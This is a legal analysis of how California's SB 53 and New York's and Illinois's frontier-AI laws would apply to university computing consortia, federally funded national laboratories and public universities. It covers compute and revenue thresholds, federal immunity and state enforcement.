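Sharing a training run could keep every participant below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Suppose Columbia did the first 6 × 10^25 operations, then handed the unfinished model to NYU, which did another 6 × 10^25. The finished model would be a frontier model, but if each developer counts only its own computing, neither university would be a frontier developer.

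New York and Illinois define "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so two universities carrying out a common plan could be a single developer whose computing adds up to 1.2 × 10^26 operations. New York's research exception would probably still protect them, since every member of the group would be an exempt college, but they would have no such protection in Illinois.

California's law does not have the phrase, because it does not define "person". A California regulator could argue that each partner in a joint run used all of the run's computing power. That argument is plausible if both teams worked on the run from beginning to end, but weaker if one team did its share and passed on the weights. The regulator might then have to rely on the broader reading of the threshold, which would also count the earlier computing toward the total of the last university to train the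 model.

Even in New York, the phrase works badly when one partner is a state university, because a group "of persons" cannot include SUNY if SUNY is not a person. If Columbia and SUNY divided a project equally, the group might consist of Columbia alone, with only half of the computing. A court would probably try to avoid that result, but the wording allows it.

The laws also do not specify which member of a group must publish the transparency report or pay a penalty. A loose group of universities has no website or bank account of its own, so the members would need to settle this in a contract. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have addressed a related problem by letting courts hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had unreasonably arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability. SB 53 has no equivalent rule.

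### Whose revenue counts

The revenue of a developer's affiliates counts towards the $500 million threshold, but affiliation requires control. Using the same computer, giving a grant or belonging to the same consortium is not control. If a start-up with $5 million in revenue trained a frontier model alongside Columbia, Columbia's billions in revenue would not count towards the start-up's total.

If a large AI company owned most of the start-up, however, the company's revenue would count, so it could not avoid the heavier duties by training models through a small subsidiary on a public machine.

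The rule is harder to apply to a consortium. Empire AI's $500 million is a total for several years of construction and operation, so the corporation's own yearly revenue is probably below the threshold. No single member seems to control the corporation. SUNY has more board members on Harrison's list than any other institution, but they hold only two of the 14 votes.

However, the definition of "person" could also matter here. If the members acted in concert to run the consortium, one could argue that together they were a "person" controlling it, and that their combined revenue counted. Columbia, Cornell and NYU alone would take the total far above $500 million. New York exempts Empire AI, but a similar consortium in Illinois would have no exemption. If it trained a frontier model, it might have to publish a safety framework and pay for yearly audits, even if its own income was modest.

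### What New York's exemption of Empire AI covers

New York exempts the consortium and the institute by name but does not mention the consortium's members or the people who use its machines. The exemption makes sense for the consortium because a not-for-profit corporation with mostly private members is much more likely than SUNY to count as a person. Its users have to rely on other parts of the law.

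| Who trains the model on Empire AI | Likely frontier developer | Position under New York's law |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium staff | The consortium | Exempt, whatever the purpose |
| Columbia researchers | Columbia | Exempt while doing academic research on AI models |
| SUNY researchers | Probably nobody | No duties |
| Flatiron researchers | The Simons Foundation | Not exempt |
| A small business | The business | Not exempt |
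| Columbia researchers and a start-up's engineers | Both | Only Columbia can be exempt |

The legislature expected businesses to use the facility. From May 2027, the state must publish a yearly report that lists the institute's private-sector partners and gives the number of small businesses with access to its supercomputer, according to the New York State Senate's *Empire AI consortium reports* (2024). The governor also said in a 2024 announcement that the project would help universities incubate AI start-ups.

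A business that trained a frontier model there might claim the exemption anyway. Section 361 defines the institute as a facility, and a facility cannot publish a report or break a law. The business could argue that the exemption has no effect unless it also covers the work people do there.

This argument is probably wrong. The rest of the list consists of organizations, so the legislature more likely named the institute to make clear that it was not a separate body with its own duties. The business's reading would also let a company avoid the state's safety law by using a state-subsidized computer. And it might not cover Beta, since it is unclear whether "the institute" includes the earlier machines or only the permanent centre.

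Anyone without an exemption would face a practical security problem. Empire AI's terms allow only non-confidential data on its systems, which do not meet federal standards for handling sensitive government information. Most developers would consider the unreleased weights of a frontier model confidential. A large frontier developer must publish a description of how it protects those weights, which would be difficult if it had stored them on a system not meant for confidential data.

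### The duties SB 1047 would have put on operators

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have regulated the operator as well as the developer. Besides checking who a customer was and whether it intended to train a model that the bill covered, anyone running a large computing cluster had to:

- repeat those checks each time the customer again used enough computing to train such a model
- keep the internet addresses that the customer used for access, and the times of access
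- keep records for seven years and give them to the attorney general on request
- be able to shut down the customer's training run or model promptly.

Operators would have faced much lower penalties than developers. An operator could have paid up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, up to a total of $10 million for related violations. A developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have paid 10% of the cost of the computing, or $16 million for a $160 million run.

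An earlier version of SB 1047 also required operators to publish uniform prices, so its drafters added an exception letting them give public bodies and academics free or cheaper access. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes the price rule, which the final bill omitted.

The clusters that university consortia run today would have been too small for these duties to apply. SB 1047 defined a computing cluster as one with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s using 16-bit numbers. By the generous estimate above, Beta has about 4% of that. The duties would also have applied only to a "person", a term that probably did not include public universities.

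None of the three current laws gives operators such duties. An operator that noticed a customer training a frontier model would not have to ask who the customer was or tell the state. If someone stole the weights from the operator's storage and people were hurt, only the developer would have to report it. The operator might learn of the theft first, so a careful developer would have a contract requiring the operator to tell it about any theft.

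WBJB's *Governor Sherrill Launches NJ Supercomputer Initiative to Drive Innovation* (2026) describes a planned supercomputer backed by a partnership of more than $125 million between New Jersey, its eight research universities and private donors. Its users will include entrepreneurs and businesses, and SHI International, an IT company investing $25 million, will host and operate it. New Jersey has no frontier-AI law. If a start-up trained a frontier model on the machine and made it available in New York, the start-up would be the developer under New York's law, and SHI would have no duties under that law. New York's exemption for Empire AI would not cover the start-up.

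### Whether CalCompute exists yet

CalCompute is still only a plan. Unlike Empire AI's consortium, the one in section 11546.8 of California's Government Code, which SB 53 added, is a temporary planning group within a state agency, and it would not own, operate or use a computer. Writing a report would not make it a frontier developer. It has four seats for universities and national laboratories, three for labour organizations, three for interested groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates, and four for technology experts.

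In May 2026, the UC CalCompute Coalition, an advocacy group campaigning for CalCompute's funding, reported in *Primary Documents* that the legislature had not provided the money the section needs to take effect. The coalition added in *What the Consortium Does* that nobody had yet appointed the consortium's members. It is unclear whether the 2026–27 state budget changed this, and the consortium does not appear to have published a report.

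The consortium was therefore unlikely to meet its deadline of 1 January 2027. Three authorities would have had to choose 14 unpaid members, who would then have had a few months to address costs, governance, access, staffing and partnerships. Missing the date would not break the law if the legislature had provided no money, because the section setting the deadline has yet to take effect.

The University of California, CalCompute's preferred host, has been considering other AI projects. CalMatters reported in November 2026 that a committee formed by the university president's office had recommended that the university develop its own AI systems alongside commercial products. The university had not yet made a formal proposal.

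### Training on CalCompute

If California builds CalCompute within the University of California, the Regents would probably host and operate it, and they would employ many of its users. If a Berkeley team trained a model there, the Regents would hold all three roles as one legal body, so it would not matter which role made someone the developer. The only remaining question would be whether the Regents are a "person" under SB 53.

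If a Stanford team trained a model on the same machine, Stanford would be the developer, and no research exception would protect it. Storing the weights on CalCompute would not count as deploying the model, because the operator would not receive it for its own use. Letting Berkeley researchers use the finished model probably would count as deployment, unless the main purpose was to develop or evaluate it.

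A start-up would become a frontier developer as soon as it began a run on CalCompute that it intended to take past 10^26 operations. Free computing would count too, because the threshold is based on the number of operations. With revenue below $500 million, the start-up would have only the lighter duties and would face no civil penalty for breaking them.

The university's help could complicate the question of who the developer is. Under section 11546.8, CalCompute must include staff to "support, train, and facilitate the use of" the platform. "Train" presumably means teaching people to use it, and an engineer who keeps the machine running is not training a model. But if university researchers designed the model with the start-up, the Regents might be a second developer. They would then have the full duties, while the start-up would still have only the lighter ones. The university would therefore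 have good reason to define its staff's role in writing before the training run began.

If the start-up lost control of its model and someone was injured, the start-up would have to report the incident, but the university, as the operator, would not. However, SB 53 also requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept incident reports from the public, so CalCompute's staff could report what they had seen.

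The planning consortium could go further than SB 53. Its report must recommend how CalCompute should choose users and projects, and it could propose that anyone training a frontier model on the machine publish a transparency report, report incidents and accept the operator's right to stop the run. These conditions would apply to Berkeley, Stanford and a start-up alike, however "person" is interpreted. Empire AI could set the same conditions without new legislation. Its users already agree that it may publish their project's title, summary and lead researcher, and it could also require incident reports from the Columbia and SUNY teams that New York's law leaves out.

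## Whether state law binds federally funded laboratories

States have almost no power over federal agencies, but they have their usual power over universities that only hold federal grants. Their power over contractors that run federal laboratories is in between. These contractors matter most in practice, because the Department of Energy's laboratories have the only public computers clearly large enough to train a frontier model. Courts let states apply many general laws to federal contractors, but not laws that control federal work. No court appears to have decided whether states can apply a frontier-AI law to these contractors.

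### Federal agencies and grant holders

If federal employees trained a frontier model at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, the state could not make NASA publish a transparency report. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which places federal law above state law, protects federal agencies from direct state regulation unless Congress clearly consents. NASA also seems to fall outside the definition of "person" in the New York and Illinois laws because it is a government body.

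A federal grant gives a university no such protection. If Stanford trained a frontier model with a National Science Foundation grant, its staff would do the work and the university would normally own the results, so SB 53 would apply just as if a private donor had paid. Federal funding would not exempt Cornell from New York's law either, though Cornell could rely on that law's research exception.

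Grant holders would have a federal defence against a state law that targeted them, such as one that required incident reports only from universities with federal funding, but none of the three laws targets grant holders.

### Who runs the laboratories

| Laboratory | State | Operator | Type of operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Berkeley | California | Regents of the University of California | State university |
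| Lawrence Livermore | California | Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC | Company whose partners include the University of California and Bechtel |
| SLAC | California | Stanford University | Private university |
| Brookhaven | New York | Brookhaven Science Associates, LLC | Company set up for Stony Brook University and Battelle, a research nonprofit |
| Argonne | Illinois | UChicago Argonne, LLC | Company owned by the University of Chicago |

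The operators of Brookhaven and Argonne are limited liability companies, so they easily meet the definitions of "person" in New York and Illinois, which both list a "limited liability company". Brookhaven's operator is slightly harder to classify because it is tied to Stony Brook, a SUNY campus. But SUNY's interest in the company runs through a private nonprofit foundation, and the other participant, Battelle, is also private, so a court would probably treat the company as nongovernmental.

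In California, Stanford and the operator of Livermore both count as "persons" on any plausible reading. The Regents might not, for the reasons that make the University of California's status doubtful in general. At the Berkeley laboratory, they could therefore argue both that they are not a "person" and that the work is federal. For a model trained at UC Berkeley without a federal contract, they could make only the first argument.

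Most or all of these operators would be large frontier developers if they trained a frontier model. Stanford and the University of California have billions of dollars in revenue of their own, and the University of Chicago's revenue would count towards its subsidiary's total. The status of the other two companies depends partly on whether the Department's payments to them for running a laboratory count as "gross revenues".

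The Department can also replace a laboratory's operator. If a state university took over Argonne, the Illinois Act might stop applying to the laboratory even if its scientists and their work stayed the same.

### What federal immunity protects

Intergovernmental immunity bars states from regulating the federal government directly or discriminating against it or its contractors. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Washington State law that made it easier for workers at Hanford, a former nuclear weapons site, to claim compensation for illness, but only if they worked for the United States. The law was invalid because it gave the federal government costs that state and private employers did not bear. The Court also explained that states are allowed to raise the federal government's costs through neutral laws.

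Direct regulation is harder to identify when a contractor does the federal government's work. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), a mechanic had broken his ankle in a fall at a federally owned nuclear fuel plant in Ohio, which Goodyear ran for the Department of Energy. Ohio increased an injured worker's compensation by 15% to 50% if the employer had violated a state safety rule. The mechanic claimed the increase because a bolt stuck out of a scaffold.

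The Court let the worker pursue his claim because Congress had allowed states to apply their workers' compensation laws on federal premises. It said that a state could not directly regulate a federally owned facility performing a federal function without clear permission from Congress, even if a private contractor ran the facility. An earlier case had stopped Kentucky from requiring a pollution permit for a similar plant. The Court saw no important difference between requiring a permit and ordering compliance with state rules, because either would let the state dictate how the federal work was done.

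California lost under the same rule in *The Boeing Company v. Raphael* (2014), often called *Boeing v. Movassaghi*, which was decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The Department of Energy had hired Boeing to clean up radioactive contamination at a former rocket and reactor site near Los Angeles. California then passed a law requiring the land to be clean enough for subsistence farming, a stricter standard than the Department's.

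The court held that California had regulated the federal government directly by replacing the standard in Boeing's federal contract. The law was also discriminatory, because it set a stricter standard for this site than for others in the state. The court distinguished general taxes, which raise a contractor's costs without changing what the contractor has to do.

Boeing had also done commercial work at the site, some of it under California licences, which the decision did not affect. The protection covered only the company's work for the federal government.

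The Ninth Circuit's *The GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022) made the distinction between costs and control more explicit. California had banned private detention centres, which Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used for almost all its detention in the state. The court ruled 8–3 that the ban unlawfully overrode ICE's choice of who would do its work. But the majority also said that contractors have much narrower protection than federal employees, correcting the court's earlier statement that treated them alike.

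The three dissenters thought that immunity applied only to direct regulation and discrimination, and that a ban on private operators was not direct regulation. They would have dealt with other conflicts through preemption, which depends on whether Congress meant to displace the state law.

Two 2025 appeals court decisions fit the distinction between costs and control. In *Nwauzor v. GEO Group*, the Ninth Circuit required a private detention company to pay Washington State's minimum wage to detainees who worked for it. In *CoreCivic v. Governor of New Jersey*, the Third Circuit held that New Jersey could not stop a company from running an immigration detention centre for the federal government.

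### Why a disclosure law might bind a contractor

A state could argue that a transparency report adds a little paperwork but does not interfere with the federal work. The rules apply equally to OpenAI and to Argonne's contractor, so they do not single out the federal government. They do not forbid anyone to train or release a model, and they let each developer write its own safety framework.

The most helpful precedent for the state is *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), which the Ninth Circuit discussed in *GEO Group*. North Dakota required out-of-state companies that supplied liquor to military bases to report their shipments and label the bottles. The justices disagreed about the labels, but all nine voted to uphold the reporting rule.

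States can also sometimes regulate how federal contractors work. In 1940 the Supreme Court let New York enforce a safety rule about planks on building sites against a federal construction contractor. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit held that federal law did not preempt California's inspections of immigration detention centres. Requiring a laboratory to list the languages its model supports seems less intrusive than those inspections.

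### Why the laboratory might be protected

A contractor that runs a federal laboratory with federal equipment, under the Department's direction, is much closer to the contractor in *Goodyear* than to the liquor suppliers in *North Dakota*, who sold goods to the government but did not run the base. Congress does not appear to have authorized states to apply AI safety laws at federal laboratories.

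The duty to follow a safety framework creates the clearest conflict. Suppose Livermore's framework required an outside assessment before scientists could use a new model widely, and the Department told the laboratory to start using the model immediately. If the contractor obeyed, California's attorney general could seek a penalty. A state court would then review how a nuclear weapons laboratory carried out federal instructions, which looks like the kind of state control that the courts rejected in *Boeing* and *GEO Group*.

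The contractor could also object to the disclosure statement that New York and Illinois require a large frontier developer to file before it develops a model. In *Leslie Miller v. Arkansas* (1956), the Supreme Court held that a state could not require a federal building contractor to have a state licence. The comparison is imperfect because Arkansas could refuse a licence, whereas the developer only has to file a form and pay a share of the regulator's costs. But filing is still a condition on starting federal work.

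University ownership of the land would probably not help the state apply its law to a federal laboratory. Stanford owns the land under SLAC and leases it to the Department, and the Berkeley laboratory is also on university land. In *Boeing*, the Ninth Circuit protected the federal cleanup even though the company owned most of the site and leased 90 acres to the Department.

The contractor has the stronger argument against the framework, the disclosure statement and Illinois's audit. Transparency and incident reports are a closer question, because *North Dakota* supports them but the broad language in *Goodyear* could cover any order to a contractor about its federal work. A court could uphold the reports and block the other duties, because SB 53's severability clause preserves the rest of the law if a court invalidates one application.

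The result might also differ between states because they are in different federal appeals circuits. In *United States v. Town of Windsor* (1985), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, reasoned that enforcing a regulation against contractors could have the same effect as enforcing it against the government. That reasoning would help Brookhaven. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, took a narrower view of direct regulation in *McHenry County v. Raoul* (2022), upholding an Illinois law that stopped state and local bodies from contracting to hold immigration detainees. However, that law regulated Illinois's own public bodies, so the case offers only limited support for regulating Argonne's contractor.

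### Whether New York's exemptions discriminate

Brookhaven's contractor would have another argument in New York, because the state's exemptions cover local colleges and Empire AI but not the contractor. Unless federal immunity applied, the contractor would have duties when doing research that Empire AI's staff could do without those duties.

In *Boeing*, the Ninth Circuit said that a state discriminates if it treats someone else better than it treats the federal government. It relied partly on *Davis v. Michigan Department of Treasury* (1989), in which the Supreme Court held that Michigan could not tax federal pensions while exempting the pensions of its own retired employees. Brookhaven's contractor could argue that New York had similarly favoured a state-funded project over a federal one.

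New York could answer that it treats Brookhaven the same way as the Flatiron Institute or a start-up, neither of which is exempt. The argument works well against the complaint about colleges, since that exemption covers private colleges and depends on the kind of work they do. It is less convincing for Empire AI, because the legislature exempted a state-funded competitor by name and did not limit the exemption to research.

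### What the statutes leave to the federal government

Section 5 of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) gives contractors some protection that does not depend on the Constitution. The law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's federal contract. It does not define that phrase, which most naturally means that the developer cannot obey both the law and the contract. If a contract barred Livermore's operator from telling anyone outside the federal government about a security breach, the operator would not have to report the breach to California. A contract that only made compliance more expensive would not exempt the operator.

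The Department's standard laboratory contracts require contractors to obey "applicable" state laws, which may make a conflict less likely. This does not settle the constitutional question, because a state law that the Constitution blocks is not applicable, and only Congress can consent to direct state regulation of federal work.

The Department could also create a conflict deliberately by negotiating a new contract term that forbids its laboratories to publish safety frameworks. SB 53's clause is not limited to contracts that existed when the law passed, so the term would free the laboratories from the framework duty in California without a court case.

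The clause could also cover a university's research contract and perhaps a grant. In *Department of Education v. California* (2025), the US Supreme Court treated a dispute over cancelled education grants as probably a contract claim. But most grants encourage researchers to publish their work, so a strict conflict with a disclosure law would be rare.

Neither New York's definitions nor the engrossed Illinois bill has a clause like this. Brookhaven's contractor would have to find protection elsewhere in New York's law or rely on the Constitution.

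SB 53 and the texts from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly all exclude lawful federal activity from "catastrophic risk". This exclusion narrows the risks that a developer has to consider, but it does not exempt the developer. Livermore's operator would not have to assess the risk that government scientists might lawfully use its model to design a nuclear weapon, but it would still have to consider whether a terrorist group could use the model to design one.

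The exclusion also leaves part of the incident-reporting duty unchanged. If a model's weights were stolen or its developer lost control of it, and someone was injured as a result, the developer would have to report the incident even if it did not meet the definition of catastrophic risk.

California and Illinois let developers redact published documents to protect national security or comply with federal law. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as the security concern allows. New York's law probably has a similar rule, because most of its text comes from California's, but the definitions do not show whether it does.

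In California and Illinois, this permission covers documents that a developer publishes but not incident reports that it sends to state officials. Federal secrecy law would require a laboratory to leave classified information out of a report to an official who lacked clearance. Officials in both states must "strongly consider" national security before passing a report on, but by then the laboratory has already disclosed the information to them.

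Illinois's audit raises the same problem because the auditor is entitled to unredacted material. The developer can require the auditor to read documents on site and ban copying or note-taking. Those precautions would suit a company's trade secrets, but they would not authorize a private auditor to read classified files.

The Department could avoid some of these conflicts by issuing a rule that requires its laboratories to report serious AI incidents to federal officials, if the states then designated that rule as equivalent to their own.

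### A model from Argonne

Suppose UChicago Argonne trained a general-purpose scientific model with 2 × 10^26 operations on its Aurora supercomputer and released the weights in 2028. Suppose also that the Department of Energy had paid for the work, chosen its goals and approved the release. Such a project is plausible because the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, directs the Department to develop foundation models for science.

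Federal immunity aside, the contractor would be a frontier developer because it is a limited liability company and its staff trained the model. With the University of Chicago's revenue included, it would be a large frontier developer. It would have to file a disclosure statement before starting, adopt a safety framework, commission yearly audits and publish a transparency report alongside the weights.

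Federal immunity would be strongest during training. The contractor would be using a federal machine to carry out a federal programme, so Illinois probably could not require it to file a disclosure statement beforehand or penalize it for departing from its framework.

The release is a harder case. Illinois could argue that the model was now public and that a short report would not stop the Department from releasing it. The laboratory would probably publish most of the required information in a model card anyway. The contractor could reply that the release was the last step of the federal programme and that a state may not attach conditions to it. The report is so brief that a court might well side with Illinois, although the contractor has a serious argument under *Goodyear*.

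If a user later lost control of the model and someone died, Illinois would want a report within 72 hours. This is the state's strongest claim, because the report would concern an injury to the public and requiring it would not dictate how the laboratory does its research. The contractor might still prefer to report to the Department and let federal officials inform the state.

If the contractor instead licensed the model to a drug company for a fee, Illinois could compare the deal to Boeing's commercial work. The contractor could answer that Congress has made transferring technology to industry part of the laboratories' mission. The contractor's claim would be weaker if the University of Chicago kept the profits, and weaker still if the university had trained the model for its own purposes without a federal programme.

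Californians and New Yorkers could also download the weights, so those states might claim their laws applied too. The contractor could then invoke SB 53's contract clause, because it covers any federal contract with a frontier developer, not only those for laboratories in California.

Federal immunity would not pass to people who downloaded the model. A company that built a product on it would be acting on its own behalf, and its duties would depend on how it had modified the model and whose computing counted towards the threshold.

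## Whether a state could enforce these laws against a public university

Only California's attorney general can sue for SB 53's civil penalty. If a court decided that the law covers the University of California, and the university released a frontier model without a transparency report, one part of the state's government would have to sue another to collect the penalty. California courts have allowed similar penalties against local public bodies, and the university's constitutional independence would probably exempt it from only some of the law's duties. A public university in another state would be much harder to penalize.

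Enforcement is mainly a California question, because the New York and Illinois laws seem to leave out public universities altogether.

### Whether California can fine a public body

Sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue a state without its consent, would not help the university, because the immunity belongs to the state and the state would be the one suing.

The university would more likely rely on section 818 of California's Government Code, which protects public entities from damages meant mainly to punish them. A penalty of up to $1 million for failing to publish a document looks punitive. A related section lists the Regents of the University of California and the trustees of California State University as public entities.

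California's courts have read section 818 narrowly. *People ex rel. Younger v. Superior Court* (1976) arose after intruders opened valves on storage tanks at the Port of Oakland, a public body, and 125,000 gallons of oil ran into an estuary. State law allowed civil penalties of up to $6,000 a day. The California Supreme Court held that the port could be liable for these penalties because they were not purely punitive. They also compensated the public for harm that nobody could measure exactly, and the money went into a fund for cleaning up pollution.

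That reasoning does not fit SB 53 well. The law does not reserve the penalties it collects for repairing harm, and a missing report may not have harmed anyone.

The California Supreme Court's *Kizer v. County of San Mateo* (1991) is more useful to the attorney general. State inspectors had cited a county nursing home for violations that they blamed for one patient's death and for serious danger to two others, and fined the county $27,750. The court upheld the state's power to impose the fines. It reasoned that section 818 limits what people can recover when they sue a public body over an injury, but does not cover penalties that the legislature sets to enforce safety rules. Those penalties are meant mainly to make people obey the rules, and the state can collect them without proving injury or malice.

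SB 53's penalty works in much the same way. The attorney general would have to prove that the university failed to publish a document or broke its own safety framework, but not that it injured anyone.

San Mateo County also argued that the state could hold public nursing homes to the same standards as private ones without fining them. The court rejected this two-tier system. The University of California would be making a similar argument if it accepted that SB 53 applied to it but denied that it could owe a penalty.

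The comparison is limited because the nursing-home law expressly required regulators to apply the same standards to government facilities, and SB 53 has no such requirement. Nursing homes also faced a maximum basic fine of only $25,000.

Later decisions have kept the distinction between penalties and punitive damages. In *Los Angeles County Metropolitan Transportation Authority v. Superior Court* (2004), the California Court of Appeal let a man seek a $25,000 civil penalty from a public transit agency under a civil rights law. But in *Los Angeles Unified School Dist. v. Superior Court*, the California Supreme Court refused to let a victim of childhood sexual abuse seek triple damages from a school district. The lower court had reasoned that ordinary damages would already compensate the victim fully, so anything more was punishment. According to a case summary by the law firm GMSR, the Supreme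 Court affirmed that ruling in full in June 2023. SB 53's penalty resembles the one in the first case more than the damages in the second, because it is a civil penalty set by statute and not a multiple of a victim's losses.

All of these defendants were local bodies, not parts of the state government. A court might see less point in fining a state university, because the money would only move from one public budget to another. That objection is weaker for the University of California than for most state bodies, since its hospitals bring in far more money than the legislature gives it.

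The attorney general also acts as a lawyer for much of the state government. In *People ex rel. Deukmejian v. Brown* (1981), the California Supreme Court stopped an attorney general from suing officials he had been advising about the same dispute. The university has its own lawyers, so this conflict would arise only if it had asked the attorney general for advice about SB 53.

SB 53 might be enforceable by means other than a penalty. California courts can issue a writ of mandate, which orders a public body to perform a clear legal duty. SB 53 lets only the attorney general seek the penalty but does not mention these writs, so a citizens' group might ask a court to make the university publish its transparency report. The university could reply that the legislature meant the penalty to be the only remedy, and it is hard to predict which side would win.

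### The university's constitutional autonomy

Article IX, section 9 of California's constitution gives the Regents "full powers of organization and government" over the University of California. It lets the legislature intervene only for a few purposes, such as protecting the university's funds. If courts applied those words literally, very few state laws would bind the university.

In *San Francisco Labor Council v. Regents* (1980), unions relied on a statute that required the university to pay certain workers at least the prevailing local wage. The California Supreme Court held that the statute was unconstitutional because the university's wages were its own internal affair. But the court also described the kinds of law that do bind the university:

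- **Conditions on money.** The legislature decides how much state money the university gets and can attach conditions to it.
- **General public-protection laws.** The university has to follow laws that protect health, safety or welfare and also apply to private people and companies. The court's example was workers' compensation.
- **Laws for public agencies on statewide matters.** These bind the university if they do not interfere with its internal affairs.

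SB 53 looks like a general public-protection law because its purpose is public safety and a public university would owe the same duties under it as OpenAI or Stanford.

The University of California may be exempt from some of these duties even though they also apply to private developers. Overtime laws apply to private employers, but in *Kim v. Regents of the University of California* (2000), a Court of Appeal held that the university did not have to follow them. A court could similarly decide that how the university supervises its researchers is an internal affair.

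The duty to report incidents is the most likely to pass this test, because it concerns people outside the laboratory and does not tell the university how to run the laboratory. The duty to produce a transparency report is almost as easy to defend, because it would apply only when the university gave a model to outsiders. The duty to follow a safety framework is more doubtful because it covers decisions inside the university, such as when researchers may use a new model. The Regents write the framework themselves, which helps the state, but the attorney general would decide whether to sue over a breach.

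The legislature could avoid this dispute by attaching conditions to the university's funding. On 18 November 2026, the Regents approved asking the state for $200 million to start an AI institute. According to the Los Angeles Times' *UC jumps into AI with systemwide OpenAI deal as faculty urge caution*, the institute would test advanced models for safety and share powerful computers with state agencies, colleges and universities. The legislature could fund it on condition that anyone training a frontier model there followed SB 53's duties. The condition would bind the university even if it was not a "person" under the law. But the university usually gets only a fraction of what it requests, so the institute may never be created.

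### California State University

California State University does not have the University of California's constitutional protection. The legislature created the Cal State system by statute and can regulate its internal affairs as it does those of other state agencies. If lawmakers amended SB 53 to name both university systems, Cal State would have to meet every duty, while the University of California could still challenge some of them.

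Without an amendment, Cal State is less likely to be covered than the Regents. It is a more ordinary part of the state government, so a court would be less willing to treat it as a "person". If a court did, Cal State's revenue of several billion dollars a year would make it a large frontier developer, and section 818 would protect it no better than it protects the Regents.

### A public university in another state

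Suppose SB 53 applied to the University of Michigan, and the university trained a frontier model and put the weights online without a transparency report. If Californians downloaded them, California's attorney general would want to sue in a California court.

The university's status would have been less of an obstacle forty years ago. In *Nevada v. Hall* (1979), the US Supreme Court let people injured in a car crash involving a University of Nevada employee in California sue Nevada in California's courts. The Court overruled that decision by five votes to four in *Franchise Tax Board of California v. Hyatt* (2019), in which an inventor had sued California's tax agency in Nevada's courts over its audit of him. It held that a private person cannot sue a state in another state's courts unless the state being sued consents.

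*Hyatt* does not exactly cover this case because the plaintiff would be California, not a private person. But federal law gives the US Supreme Court exclusive power to hear disputes between states. This keeps a state from being judged by its opponent's courts, and the states accepted the Court's authority over these disputes when they joined the Union. So if suing the University of Michigan amounted to suing Michigan, a California court would have to dismiss the case.

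California could then ask the US Supreme Court to hear it, but the Court often refuses permission to file such cases. The Court also held in *Wisconsin v. Pelican Insurance Co.* (1888) that it would not enforce one state's penalties in a case brought directly to it. Wisconsin had fined an out-of-state insurer for failing to send reports to a state official, and California's case would be very similar. California might therefore have no court in which to collect its penalty.

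### When a university is an arm of its state

If the University of Michigan claimed immunity, California's best answer would be that the university is legally separate from the state of Michigan. A state's immunity covers arms of the state but not separate bodies it has created. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Galette v. New Jersey Transit Corporation* (2026) made this argument easier.

In March 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously held that New Jersey Transit, a state-created corporation, is not an arm of New Jersey. Its buses had hit a pedestrian in Manhattan and a car in Philadelphia, and an injured person sued in each state. New York's highest court let the New York case proceed, while Pennsylvania's highest court dismissed the other because it considered the company an arm of New Jersey.

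The Court mainly considered how the state had set up the body. The best evidence that a body is separate from the state is that the state made it a corporation that can sue and be sued, own property, make contracts and borrow money. Courts also ask whether the state is legally responsible for judgments against the body. New Jersey was not responsible, because by statute the company's debts were not the state's.

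The Court gave much less weight to other links with the state. New Jersey's governor could veto the board's decisions and remove its members, and the state had paid between 15% and 46% of the company's operating costs, depending on the year. The Court reasoned that a state ultimately controls everything it creates, including cities, which are not arms of the state. It also rejected the argument that a body shares the state's immunity because it does important public work.

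Many state universities are corporations. Michigan's constitution makes the University of Michigan's regents a "body corporate", and state law lets them sue and be sued. Federal appeals courts have nevertheless usually treated state universities, including Michigan, as arms of their states. *Galette* gives plaintiffs good reason to challenge those rulings, especially where the state has no legal duty to pay the university's judgments. The justices noted that they had never found a corporation to be an arm of the state if it was liable for its own judgments.

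In *Hopkins v. Clemson* (1911), a landowner claimed that a state college had built an embankment that ruined his property. The Supreme Court let him seek damages because the college was a separate corporation. But the state owned the land under the embankment, so an order to remove it might have required the state's consent. If the same reasoning applied to AI, California might be able to fine a university for failing to file a report but not obtain an order affecting a computer that another state owned.

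*Galette* does not settle every question, because a body can count as part of the state for one purpose and not for another. In *Arkansas v. Texas* (1953), for example, the US Supreme Court treated interference with a University of Arkansas contract as an injury to Arkansas itself. Michigan could argue that another state's penalty against its university likewise creates a dispute between the two states, even if the university has no immunity of its own.

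For the same reason, *Galette* does not make a state university a "nongovernmental organization" under the New York and Illinois laws. New Jersey Transit is plainly a government body, although it is not an arm of the state. SUNY could likewise lack immunity in another state's courts and still have no duties under New York's AI law.

### A consortium that a state pays for

The test is easier to apply to the Empire AI consortium, a separate not-for-profit corporation with mostly private members. New York has promised most of the consortium's money, but the justices in *Galette* gave little weight to state funding because states also fund many private nonprofits. The consortium is therefore very unlikely to be an arm of the state.

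If the consortium's staff trained a frontier model and released it in California, a California court could probably hear a case against the consortium, provided that it had enough contact with the state. New York's exemption would not protect it there. But California probably could not fine it under SB 53 unless the members' revenue counted towards the $500 million threshold.

An order to shut down the computer would raise the *Hopkins* problem, because New York owns the institute that the consortium manages.

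The group that SB 53 created to plan CalCompute is part of the state of California because it has no legal identity apart from the state agency it belongs to. If California later set up a separate nonprofit corporation to run CalCompute, that corporation would probably not share the state's immunity, even if the state provided all its funding.

### Whistleblowers at public universities

Enforcement often depends on employees willing to report a problem. SB 53 protects safety staff only if their employer is a frontier developer. If the University of California is not one, its staff have to rely on older laws.

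SB 53's whistleblower protections are strong where they apply. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, a large frontier developer must give anyone who uses its anonymous reporting channel monthly updates on the investigation, and tell its directors about the reports every quarter. An employee who sues only has to show that reporting the danger contributed to the retaliation. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing without the report. The protections also cover reports about a frontier developer's smaller general-purpose models, whereas the transparency duties cover only frontier models.

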